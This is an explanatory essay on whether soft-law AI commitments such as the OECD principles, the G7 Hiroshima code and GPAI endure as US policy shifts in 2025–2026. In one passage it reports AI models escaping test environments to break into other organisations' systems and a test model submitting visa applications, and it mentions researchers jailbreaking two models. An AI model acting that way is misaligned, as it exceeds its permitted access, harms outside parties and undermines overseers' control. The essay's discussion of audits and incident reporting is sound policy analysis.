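# Whether non-binding AI commitments last when the United States changes course

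## Non-binding AI commitments and what durability means

Since 2019, governments and companies have made many commitments on artificial intelligence (AI) that no court enforces. The best known between governments are the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries; the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued in 2023 through its "Hiroshima process"; and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), in which governments and experts work on responsible uses of AI. The United States helped create all three, but its own policy has since changed direction more than once. Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, describes how the Trump administration first rescinded earlier orders on AI oversight and then, in June 2026, set up a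 voluntary federal review of unreleased models.

These changes in American policy make a partial test possible. If companies and other governments keep to the commitments after the American government has lost interest, the texts, or something attached to them, have some influence that doesn't depend on its support. If they change their conduct to match American policy, the texts probably did little more than record what the American government already wanted.

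The United States matters so much here because it is the leading state in AI, the one whose firms and resources have the most influence on the field. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $763 billion for total American investment in AI, compared with $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France and Germany combined.

### What soft law is and why states use it

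Soft law consists of written commitments between states or companies that carry no legal penalty for breach. By contrast, a treaty binds the states that ratify it under international law, and a statute binds everyone within a legislature's jurisdiction and is enforced through courts and fines. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains the AI Principles, explains that OECD Recommendations are not legally binding, though the organisation expects the governments that adhere to them to do their best to implement them. OECD Decisions, however, bind every member that did not abstain from them.

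*International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) places soft law on a spectrum between binding treaties and purely political positions, and includes non-binding promises that create expectations about future conduct. One of its borderline cases is SALT II, an arms control treaty that President Carter signed with the Soviet Union in 1979. Carter gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Reagan administration announced in 1982 that it would not pursue it either. But Reagan promised to respect the treaty's limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and both sides kept to them for several years. The limits outlasted a change of president and a sharp turn in policy even though the treaty had no legal force. Lawyers are still working out the boundaries of soft law. In June 2026, Fife presented five draft conclusions on non-binding agreements to the International Law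 Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law (Fife, 2026).

States often choose soft law because it is quick. The OECD's expert group on AI met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted the principles that May. The G7 opened the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and had a code by the end of October. The European Union's AI Act, a statute, took about three years from proposal to adoption.

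Soft law also avoids ratification. An American president needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to make a treaty but can agree to a non-binding text without anyone's consent. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) points out that such agreements have traditionally been free of the domestic requirements that apply to binding ones, and that the executive branch has not even systematically reported them to Congress. A later president can drop a non-binding commitment just as quietly, which is a drawback for anyone who wants it to last.

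States may choose soft law because it is easy to leave, and Guzman and Meyer give two arguments for why. One is that a state that breaks a treaty loses reputation and may suffer retaliation, but its partners don't receive what it loses, whereas a wronged party to a contract collects damages. Harder law therefore deters more breaches but increases the parties' combined loss when a breach happens anyway. States do better with soft law when the expected extra loss outweighs the benefit of the extra deterrence.

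The other argument is that states unsure whether today's rule will suit them later may want a particular state to be able to break it and move the others towards a better one without formal renegotiation. But a low penalty for breaking the rule also helps a state that only wants to escape the burdens of cooperation while its partners continue to bear them. The American turn on AI fits either description. Officials in Washington may have wanted to give American firms a free hand or to move allies towards lighter rules. In the second case, allies who loosened their own rules would be using the flexibility of soft law much as Guzman and Meyer describe, even though the original commitment would not have lasted.

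Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, lists the reasons negotiators may prefer a binding text: a directly enforceable commitment, access to domestic courts, and a signal to the other side. Soft law lacks the first two and sends a weaker signal. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, adds that firms and states may ignore voluntary guidelines when commercial and political pressures are strong. A reversal by the leading state is likely to bring both kinds of pressure at once.

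### The three instruments

The OECD Council adopted the AI Principles on 22 May 2019, and a month later the leaders of the G20, a wider group of large economies, welcomed a set of principles drawn from them. The OECD counts 47 adherents, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) breaks down into 38 OECD members, the United States among them, and nine partner economies. The text has two halves. Five principles address everyone who builds or runs AI systems:

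- AI should benefit people and the planet.
- AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
- People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should have enough information to challenge its output.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe, and humans should be able to override, repair or retire one that misbehaves.
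- Those who build and run a system should answer for its proper working, keep records that make its outputs traceable, and manage its risks throughout its life.

The OECD also recommends that governments invest in research, foster the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, shape rules that work across borders, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the text more broadly in May 2024, when it added the passage on overriding and retiring systems.

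The Hiroshima code, formally the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, is narrower and more technical. The leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed it on 30 October 2023 and called on organisations that develop advanced AI to apply its eleven actions. Under the code, developers should test their models before and after release, partly through outside testers, for dangers such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and self-replication. They should publish a report on every significant new model, including its limitations and the results of safety tests, and share information about risks and incidents with governments and one another. Other actions include protecting model weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned) against theft, marking AI-generated content, and giving priority to problems such as climate change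 and global health. The G7 presented the code as voluntary guidance for the period "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". If a law later requires one of the actions, the code has done part of what its drafters intended.

Governments can support the code by joining the Hiroshima Process Friends Group. In March 2026 the group had 66 countries and regions, alongside 38 partner organisations, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Companies and other organisations can support the code by answering the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire run by the OECD about how they apply it.

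GPAI is an organisation and has no code of conduct of its own. Fourteen countries, including the United States, and the European Union set it up on 15 June 2020, according to the OECD (2026), and it merged with the OECD's own AI work in July 2024. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists 46 member countries plus the European Union, and describes a community of more than 500 experts with support centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo. A country that wants to join must adhere to the OECD principles, show that it actively promotes responsible AI, be able to nominate competent experts, and pay €20,000 a year. Existing members decide on applications by consensus.

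### Four tests of durability

A commitment is durable to the extent that, after the leading state turns against it, its members stay, it still affects their conduct, and they can still renew or tighten its text. Assessing its effect on conduct means checking both whether the conduct continues and whether the commitment is the reason for it.

Membership is the easiest to check. The United States is still on GPAI's list of members, and the Japanese ministry's page *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* lists it as a Friends Group member. GPAI has also grown, with Malta and Saudi Arabia joining in February 2026, according to the OECD. This is weak evidence, though, because staying requires almost as little of a country as leaving does. Of the 66 Friends Group members, 34 took part in the March 2026 meeting in Tokyo, and nine countries sent ministers. Counting members can also understate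 how much has been lost. Coverage, the share of the relevant activity carried out by those who still keep the commitment, matters more. If the United States left the OECD principles, 46 of 47 adherents would remain, but they would not include the home country of most of the leading AI laboratories.

The Hiroshima reporting framework makes some company conduct observable. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires a company to report at least every twelve months or risk removal from the public list, so a lapse should show within about a year. The OECD checks that the company has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether the answers are true, and it states that a listing certifies nothing. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives a figure of 25 reports for the first round. These reports are therefore good evidence that companies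 were willing to report, but much weaker evidence of how carefully they tested their models.

Renewal means that a text keeps up with the technology. The OECD has revised its principles twice, both times before the United States changed course in 2025. Its digital policy committee must report on them again by May 2029, five years after the last revision and a few months into the next American presidential term. The Hiroshima questionnaire has been updated since the American change. On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version, which covers AI agents and has different questions for model developers and for companies that only use models. The OECD also simplified the form to attract small and medium-sized firms. These changes show that the framework is being maintained, but not that its demands have become stricter, since a questionnaire can gain respondents while requiring less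 of each.

### Why the cause of conduct is hard to establish

The last of the four questions is the hardest, because answering it requires knowing what would have happened without the commitment, which nobody can observe. Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, publishes a safety report with its newest model, as the Hiroshima code recommends. The company may be following the code, but it may also be trying to reassure customers or obeying a law such as the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency in frontier AI. Such a law is a legal backstop, meaning that it requires much the same conduct as the voluntary commitment.

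The US government can also help non-binding commitments last, even without a statute. The order of June 2026 asks companies to submit unreleased models for government assessment up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, and it rules out mandatory licensing. But the federal government is also a large buyer of AI. Liu compares this with the Cybersecurity Framework, voluntary guidance that NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2014. The White House later required federal agencies to use the framework and tied it to their budgets. It then spread to private firms through government contracts, although it remains voluntary for most of them.

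The promises also overlap, so a company could satisfy much of the G7 code without changing anything. When the G7 issued the code, the developer Inflection AI welcomed it in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* as building on commitments that companies had made at the White House in July 2023. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, find that the code aligns closely with policies that G7 members already had.

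The explanations do predict different things once Washington turns against safety rules:

| Why the company publishes | What to expect after the turn |
|---|---|
| It promised to, under the Hiroshima code or a similar pledge | Publication continues, even on points that no law covers |
| EU or Californian law requires it | Publication continues on the points the law covers and thins out elsewhere |
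| Customers and public reputation | Publication follows the market, with little change when policy changes |
| Pressure or contracts from Washington | Publication weakens, and recovers if the government asks again |

Among the possible reasons a company keeps reporting, its promise and its reputation are the hardest to separate, since a commitment without penalties works largely through reputation. The reason matters because it affects whether the reports continue when US policy changes. A company that publishes for the sake of federal contracts may stop when the White House loses interest, whereas one that publishes because of European law has a reason to continue. Kerry and colleagues argue that many overlapping bodies and texts make AI governance more resilient because the others can carry on when one fails, but this holds only if they do not all fail together.

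Three comparisons help narrow the question, but each has a flaw. The most obvious one compares conduct before and after a change in American policy. It works for the OECD principles and GPAI, which already had a record of several years when American policy changed in 2025. It works badly for company reporting because the OECD opened the questionnaire on 7 February 2025, less than three weeks after the change of administration, so there is no earlier baseline.

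Another comparison is between American and Japanese firms. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists thirteen companies that committed to report at the launch, six American and seven Japanese. When the OECD published its list of organisations pledging to use the framework's second version, it included four of those six American companies and six of the seven Japanese ones. Google, Anthropic and the Japanese firm NTT were missing. One would expect a larger drop among American companies if the US government's attitude mattered, but the difference rests on only three companies. A missing pledge also doesn't prove that a company has stopped reporting. Anthropic's entry in the March 2026 action plan of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) describes the company as reporting through the framework. Japanese firms also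 have their own reasons to stay, because Japan launched the Hiroshima process.

The most informative comparison is between actions that a law requires and actions that companies have only promised. Both the EU and California require some public disclosure from frontier developers. Neither requires developers to share their evaluation reports with competitors. The Hiroshima code encourages such sharing, though it could put a developer at a disadvantage. If developers stopped sharing but kept publishing, the law would be the more likely reason they still published. If they kept doing both, that would be stronger evidence that the promise mattered. Even this comparison can undervalue soft law, because legislators borrow from it. Pasqua traces parts of the EU's AI Act to ethics guidelines that a European expert group wrote in 2019, so a company that acts only because the Act requires it may still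 be doing what a non-binding text first proposed.

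## How United States AI policy changed from 2019 to 2026

Governments turn against soft law in different ways, some more damaging than others. A government can leave a body or cancel one of its own measures (exit), decline to join something new (refusal), or try to keep other states from agreeing and acting together (obstruction). It can also take up voluntary commitments again after rejecting them (return). The second Trump administration did all four between January 2025 and December 2026, including two at once at one summit.

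### Support from 2019 to 2024

The United States supported the OECD principles in May 2019 and co-founded GPAI a year later, both during Donald Trump's first term. Trump later rejected global AI governance, after his first administration had accepted two of its main instruments.

President Biden's administration also relied on voluntary promises. In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Seven companies made safety commitments that July, and eight more joined them in September. In its July fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House also promised an executive order and an effort to pass bipartisan legislation. Like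 the Hiroshima code, the commitments were meant to serve until a law was passed. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on much the same issues took effect, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).

President Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023, the same day that the G7 leaders welcomed the Hiroshima code. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, but no legislation followed.

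### The revocation of January 2025 and the refusal in Paris

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended a domestic measure and did not withdraw the United States from any international text. In the opening section of a later order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump describes this policy as "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that the previous administration had placed on AI developers.

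The companies' voluntary commitments of 2023 have outlasted Biden's executive order, at least on paper, even though only the order had legal force. The order lasted less than fifteen months because a president can cancel a predecessor's orders with a signature. Trump couldn't cancel the companies' commitments, and the federal regulation that was supposed to replace them hasn't come. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump still opposes federal AI legislation and Congress is at an impasse over it. Whether the companies have honoured their commitments is a separate question that belongs with the record of their safety pledges.

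The United States first broke openly with other governments on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that 61 countries, including China, France and India, backed the closing statement, while the United States and Britain declined to sign it. The statement called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and for closer coordination in global AI governance.

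There is little evidence about why the United States refused to sign. The Financial Times quoted an unnamed official who said that the wording on international collaboration and multilateralism had put the Americans off. Vice President J.D. Vance's speech in Paris fits that account. He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and insisted that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips. Britain said it would sign only what served its own national interest, so its refusal isn't good evidence that it was following Washington.

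A refusal like this does little direct harm to existing commitments. The other 61 countries went ahead without the United States. The OECD had opened the Hiroshima reporting framework only four days earlier, so the administration turned down a new text while an older one it had inherited went into operation with American firms taking part.

### The memorandum of 7 January 2026

The largest exit came eleven months later. On 7 January 2026, Trump signed a memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), directing all federal agencies to immediately start withdrawing from 66 bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations and 35 outside it. On 4 February 2025, he had ordered the Secretary of State to review every intergovernmental organisation that the United States belonged to and supported, and every convention and treaty it was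 party to. He issued the memorandum after reading the results. For the UN bodies, withdrawal means ending US participation and funding as far as the law permits.

The list includes the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. It also includes the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cybersecurity. The effects on climate and internet cooperation are discussed later because those fields offer the closest comparison for AI. The International Law Commission, which is working out what soft law is, is also on the list. The United States had already decided to stay out of the commission when Fife presented draft conclusions on non-binding agreements there that June.

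The list does not include the OECD, GPAI or the G7. This is unlikely to be an oversight, because the review was meant to cover everything and its results include bodies as minor as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and the Pan American Institute of Geography and History. Trump also left the Freedom Online Coalition, a voluntary group without a treaty, so the explanation cannot be simply that voluntary bodies are harmless and require little of their members.

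The memorandum gives no reasons for what it omits, so it does not show that the administration looked at the AI principles and found them worth keeping. The OECD also works on tax, trade and economic statistics, so the United States may have stayed for reasons unrelated to AI. If so, the principles benefited from belonging to a larger organisation, and the administration may never have considered their merits.

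The omission is also provisional. Trump wrote in section 1(d) that his "review of further findings of the Secretary of State remains ongoing", so the United States could withdraw from more bodies. The memorandum does not commit it to remain in any organisation left off the list.

### Mixed signals in Delhi

Six weeks later the United States took part in the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the successor to the Paris meeting. This time it signed, joining 91 countries and international organisations in endorsing the Delhi Declaration, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The others included China, the European Union and the rest of the G7.

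Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and added that the administration had said so many times. He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states, kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". He welcomed the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but said it might be "cosmetic".

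The signature and the speech can be reconciled because the Delhi text was less demanding than the Paris one. Brookings describes the Delhi text as a declaration about spreading the benefits of AI, with references to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. The declaration calls secure and trustworthy AI "foundational", but its main subject is adoption. The Paris text called for coordination in global AI governance, which Kratsios rejects. A government could therefore decline to sign the Paris text and later sign the Delhi one without changing its position.

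Brookings suggests that the signature might show some openness to voluntary cooperation. In support, it reports that Kratsios called both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity". The speech supports this reading less than that quotation implies. Kratsios said such frameworks were "necessary to earn the public's trust in AI", in a passage about adoption inside the United States, and used the word "necessity" for the strategic autonomy of independent nations. The declaration's wording is better evidence for Brookings's reading, since the United States signed a text about voluntary cooperation.

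Still, Delhi does not show that soft law brought the United States back, because the summit series had moved towards the American position in the meantime. The first meeting, in Britain in 2023, was a closed event about the risks of AI. India admitted 300,000 people to what Brookings calls more of a trade show than a policy conference. India had its own reasons for the shift, and many poorer countries worry more about being shut out of AI than about frontier models. But the result was a declaration that the Trump administration could sign without giving anything up. The forum kept the United States, its most important member, but lost some of its original purpose.

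Kratsios also tried to obstruct international schemes by argument. He told the other governments in the room that they could use AI to benefit their own people without joining schemes that were empty gestures or took away their "national self-determination". He paired this argument with a commercial offer. American agencies would help finance purchases of American AI technology, volunteers from a new Tech Corps would help countries use it, and partner countries' own AI firms could join American export packages. He did not require countries to stay out of governance bodies to receive any of this.

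The offer suggests that the United States keeps attending in order to find customers. According to Kratsios, more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms are outside the country, and the ministers at a summit are potential buyers. That motive could keep American delegates in AI forums for a long time without making them any more supportive of safety rules. Some technical work has also continued. Brookings reports that the American AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still convenes the international network of such institutes.

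### The June order and the suspension of two models

The partial return began with domestic policy on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up the voluntary review of unreleased models. The order gives agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well models can carry out or assist cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then submit such a model for the 30-day review, and it chooses the trusted partners who get early access together with the government. The review is narrow and does not cover biological weapons, which feature in the Hiroshima code. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

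An earlier draft had a much longer review period, and the final version followed months of infighting (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would delay their products (EDUCAUSE, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*).

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used compulsion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere. Rasser (2026) reconstructs the events in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way to "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary, and the letter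 followed within about a day. The licence requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans, and did so that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). An American official confirmed the letter to reporters (Bloomberg, 2026, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*). Allies that had been using the models for cyber defence also lost access, which *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) counts among the main consequences.

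The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June Anthropic announced that it could bring back Fable 5. Anthropic had made commitments before each step. The letter of 26 June refers to a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and Lutnick lifted the ban on Fable after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them.

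The administration ruled out licensing on 2 June, then required a licence on 12 June. It could do both because section 3(c) of the order provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing scheme for new models. That limits what agencies can do under the order, but not under other laws, and Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for the 12 June directive. Rasser notes that it is unsettled whether that law reaches a foreigner who types a question to a model on an American server, since the software never leaves the country. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded any authority the government had.

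Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with proper emergency powers, because the government has few options between doing nothing and shutting a model down. The episode also showed every frontier developer what an American official can do at short notice, on disputed legal grounds, to a company that has lost the administration's trust. A company that signs a voluntary American commitment after June 2026 may believe in it, but it may also be trying to avoid a similar letter. Good compliance with later American pledges is therefore weak evidence that pledges work without the threat of government action.

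The review has been hard for outsiders to judge. On 9 September, when the framework was still confidential, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it and make the process for developing it transparent (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Anyone can compare a company's report with what the Hiroshima code requires because the code is public, but outsiders could not make that comparison with a confidential American framework.

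### The September accord, incident reports and the first deadlines

In late September 2026 the White House still seemed opposed to any new ground rules. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. On 29 September, four days after the article was published, Trump and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House.

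Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The signatories and the four main points match, so both names almost certainly refer to one document. The companies that signed are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, whose chief executive had come to the White House in May 2023 with those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, did not sign.

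Mascellino sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls should track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use, and should keep it from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team should check that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls as well.
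- An independent committee of the board should oversee all of this and receive the reports.

The language about breaking into systems was a response to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. These failures probably explain the accord better than any international commitment does, since the OECD principles and the Hiroshima code were already in place and the administration acted only when American models started hacking outside systems.

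The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The White House had presented voluntary commitments in 2023 as a step towards legislation it wanted, but in 2026 it used them as a substitute for legislation the president opposed.

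This partly overlaps with the Hiroshima code, but the code calls for developers to publish their findings, while under the accord's four layers the findings go to a committee of the company's board.

In early October Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). One of its jobs was to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, 2026). The charter it adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

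*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's four leaders warned AI companies that week about slow notification of incidents and poor corrective action, saying that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Earlier in the year, Michael had publicly called Amodei "a liar" in a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models, so not every company has reason to expect him to treat its reports neutrally. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. The warning therefore sounded like a regulation but lacked the legal basis of one, although after June no company could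 assume that the government had no other means of enforcing it.

On 3 December the six companies agreed with the task force on their first deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. Whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline is easier to check than most of the commitments in the Hiroshima code, but finding out whether the auditor saw anything important will be much harder.

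### The record by date

| Date | What the United States did | Kind of move | International AI commitments affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Supported the OECD principles | Support | Joined as an adherent |
| July to October 2023 | Secured company commitments and issued Biden's executive order | Support | Backed the Hiroshima code in the same month as the order |
| 20 January 2025 | Revoked Biden's order | Exit, from a domestic measure | None |
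| 11 February 2025 | Declined to sign the Paris statement | Refusal | One new text lacked American support |
| 7 January 2026 | Ordered withdrawal from 66 bodies | Exit | None of the three main instruments; the review continues |
| February 2026 | Signed the Delhi Declaration and spoke against global governance | Return, with obstruction by argument | A weaker text gained American support |
| 2 June 2026 | Set up a voluntary review of unreleased models | Return, at home | None |
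| 12 to 30 June 2026 | Restricted two Anthropic models under export law | Compulsion, outside soft law | None directly, though allies lost access |
| 29 September 2026 | Signed the accord with six companies | Return, at home | None |
| October 2026 | Demanded prompt incident reports | Return, at home | None |
| 3 December 2026 | Agreed dates for auditors and internal standards | Return, at home | None |

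The United States left many international forums but stayed in the main AI ones, where it argued against their purpose. When it returned to voluntary safety commitments, it did so through American arrangements that include no other government. AI soft law has therefore faced a hostile member but not yet a full withdrawal, such as the United States leaving the OECD or GPAI, disowning the Hiroshima code, or telling American companies to stop reporting under it. A commitment that survived 2025 and 2026 has passed an easier test than the climate convention, which the United States has decided to leave. But a member that stays can do damage that a departing one can't, because it still has a say in what the next text contains.

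## Why a commitment without penalties can outlast its sponsor

American officials still attend the main AI forums but now do little to promote the commitments made there. The effect on those commitments depends on what American support did. If the United States paid for the cooperation or pushed others into it, the commitments should weaken as it loses interest. If it mainly helped to set them up, they may last without it. Political scientists have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly over trade and money.

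### Theories of cooperation with and without a leader

The pessimistic view is hegemonic stability theory, which holds that international cooperation needs a hegemon, a state far stronger than the rest. Its best-known proponent, the economist Charles Kindleberger, argued that during the Depression of the 1930s Britain could no longer stabilize the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* describes how scholars extended the idea to other periods, crediting Britain with the stability of the nineteenth-century gold standard and the United States with that of the Bretton Woods monetary system, which lasted until 1971.

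Hegemonic stability theory treats international order as a public good, which benefits even those who contribute nothing. A small state gains little from its own contribution, so it waits for others to contribute, while a very large state gains enough to provide the good alone. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separates a benevolent version, where the leader provides the good for everyone, from a coercive one, where it makes others contribute. In AI, a benevolent leader might test models and share the results with all countries, while a coercive one might refuse to sell chips to countries that ignore safety rules. In both versions, cooperation should decline when the leader stops providing the good or enforcing contributions.

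Robert Keohane set out the theory in *The demand for international regimes* (1982) and argued against its gloomier conclusion in his book *After Hegemony* (1984). He distinguished creating a set of rules from maintaining one. Creating rules may require a leader, but existing rules give governments information about one another, make new agreements easier to reach and ensure that the same governments will meet again. Keohane wrote that "the high costs of regime-building help existing regimes to persist". This works only if the remaining members still want roughly the same thing. For AI, his argument favours the survival of the Hiroshima reporting framework, which already has a questionnaire, a staff to run it and a public list of respondents, so a government that dislikes parts of it may still find it easier to keep than to replace.

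Snidal also challenges the theory's assumption that states cannot act together. Without it, a group of middle-sized states can take over from the leader if what they gain from one another is worth what they contribute. Snidal shows formally that a hegemon's decline can even leave the group better off and spread the gains more fairly. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, accept this conclusion but find Snidal's argument unsound and offer a different model to support it. Neither model shows that a large enough group exists in any given field. Finding such a group is the main difficulty in AI, because so much of the activity is American.

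Kenneth Abbott and Snidal later asked why states choose soft law. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), they grade law by how binding and precise it is, and by how far it lets a third party interpret it. By that measure, even a treaty can be soft if it is vague enough. Hard law makes promises more credible but restricts governments more. A leading state therefore seems to have little reason to quit soft law, since it gave up so little freedom by joining.

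The American withdrawals of January 2026 suggest that a commitment gains little protection from being undemanding. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and that only a handful of them are on the list of 66 bodies it is leaving. Most of the other non-UN bodies on the list are forums, coalitions, funds and programmes, many without a secretariat or regular meetings of all members. The administration kept its seats where it has formal power, such as at the World Bank, and left lighter bodies where it has less influence.

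Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, doubts that free-riding, or enjoying the benefits of others' efforts without contributing, is always the main obstacle. His subject is climate policy, but he means the model to apply more widely. In the standard model, a government's payoff from acting is the value it puts on everyone's combined effort minus the cost of its own effort. Hale adds a private benefit:

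payoff = value of combined effort − cost of own effort + private benefit of own effort

Some governments and companies will act whatever others do, either because their own benefit covers the cost or because they care unusually strongly about the result. Their efforts change the costs and benefits for everyone else. California, Denmark and Germany together spent about $3.6 billion on research and subsidies for wind power between 1970 and 2000. The cost of wind power fell by 85% in that period, and places not known for environmental policy, such as Texas, later installed more of it than the pioneers.

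If Hale's model is right, some parts of the Hiroshima code will last better than others. Companies have a reason to keep protecting their model weights from theft whatever US policy is, because the weights are their property. They have less reason to keep sharing evaluation results, which helps their competitors more than themselves. Safety tests may also become cheaper as more developers build and reuse them, much as wind turbines did. But Hale expects a chain reaction to work best with many participants, because each then needs only slight encouragement from the one before. Frontier AI has few developers, and the gap in willingness between the keenest and the next may be too wide.

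### A shared reporting format

Members may keep a commitment because any one of them would lose something by leaving on its own. A shared reporting format is a good example of this coordination problem. When companies answer the same questions, customers, investors and governments can compare them. A company that answers different questions is harder to compare, so each member's best choice depends on which format the other members use.

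Put the value of all a member's dealings at 1. Let p be the share of them with partners who keep the old format, and suppose that the leading state has taken the rest to a rival one. Staying is worth p. Leaving is worth 1 − p, less a switching cost k for things like retraining staff and rebuilding records. The member stays if

p + k > 1 − p

which is the same as p > (1 − k)/2. With k = 0.2, it stays when p exceeds 0.4. A company that does 55% of its business with partners who have left would still keep the old format, because p is 0.45. At 65% it would leave.

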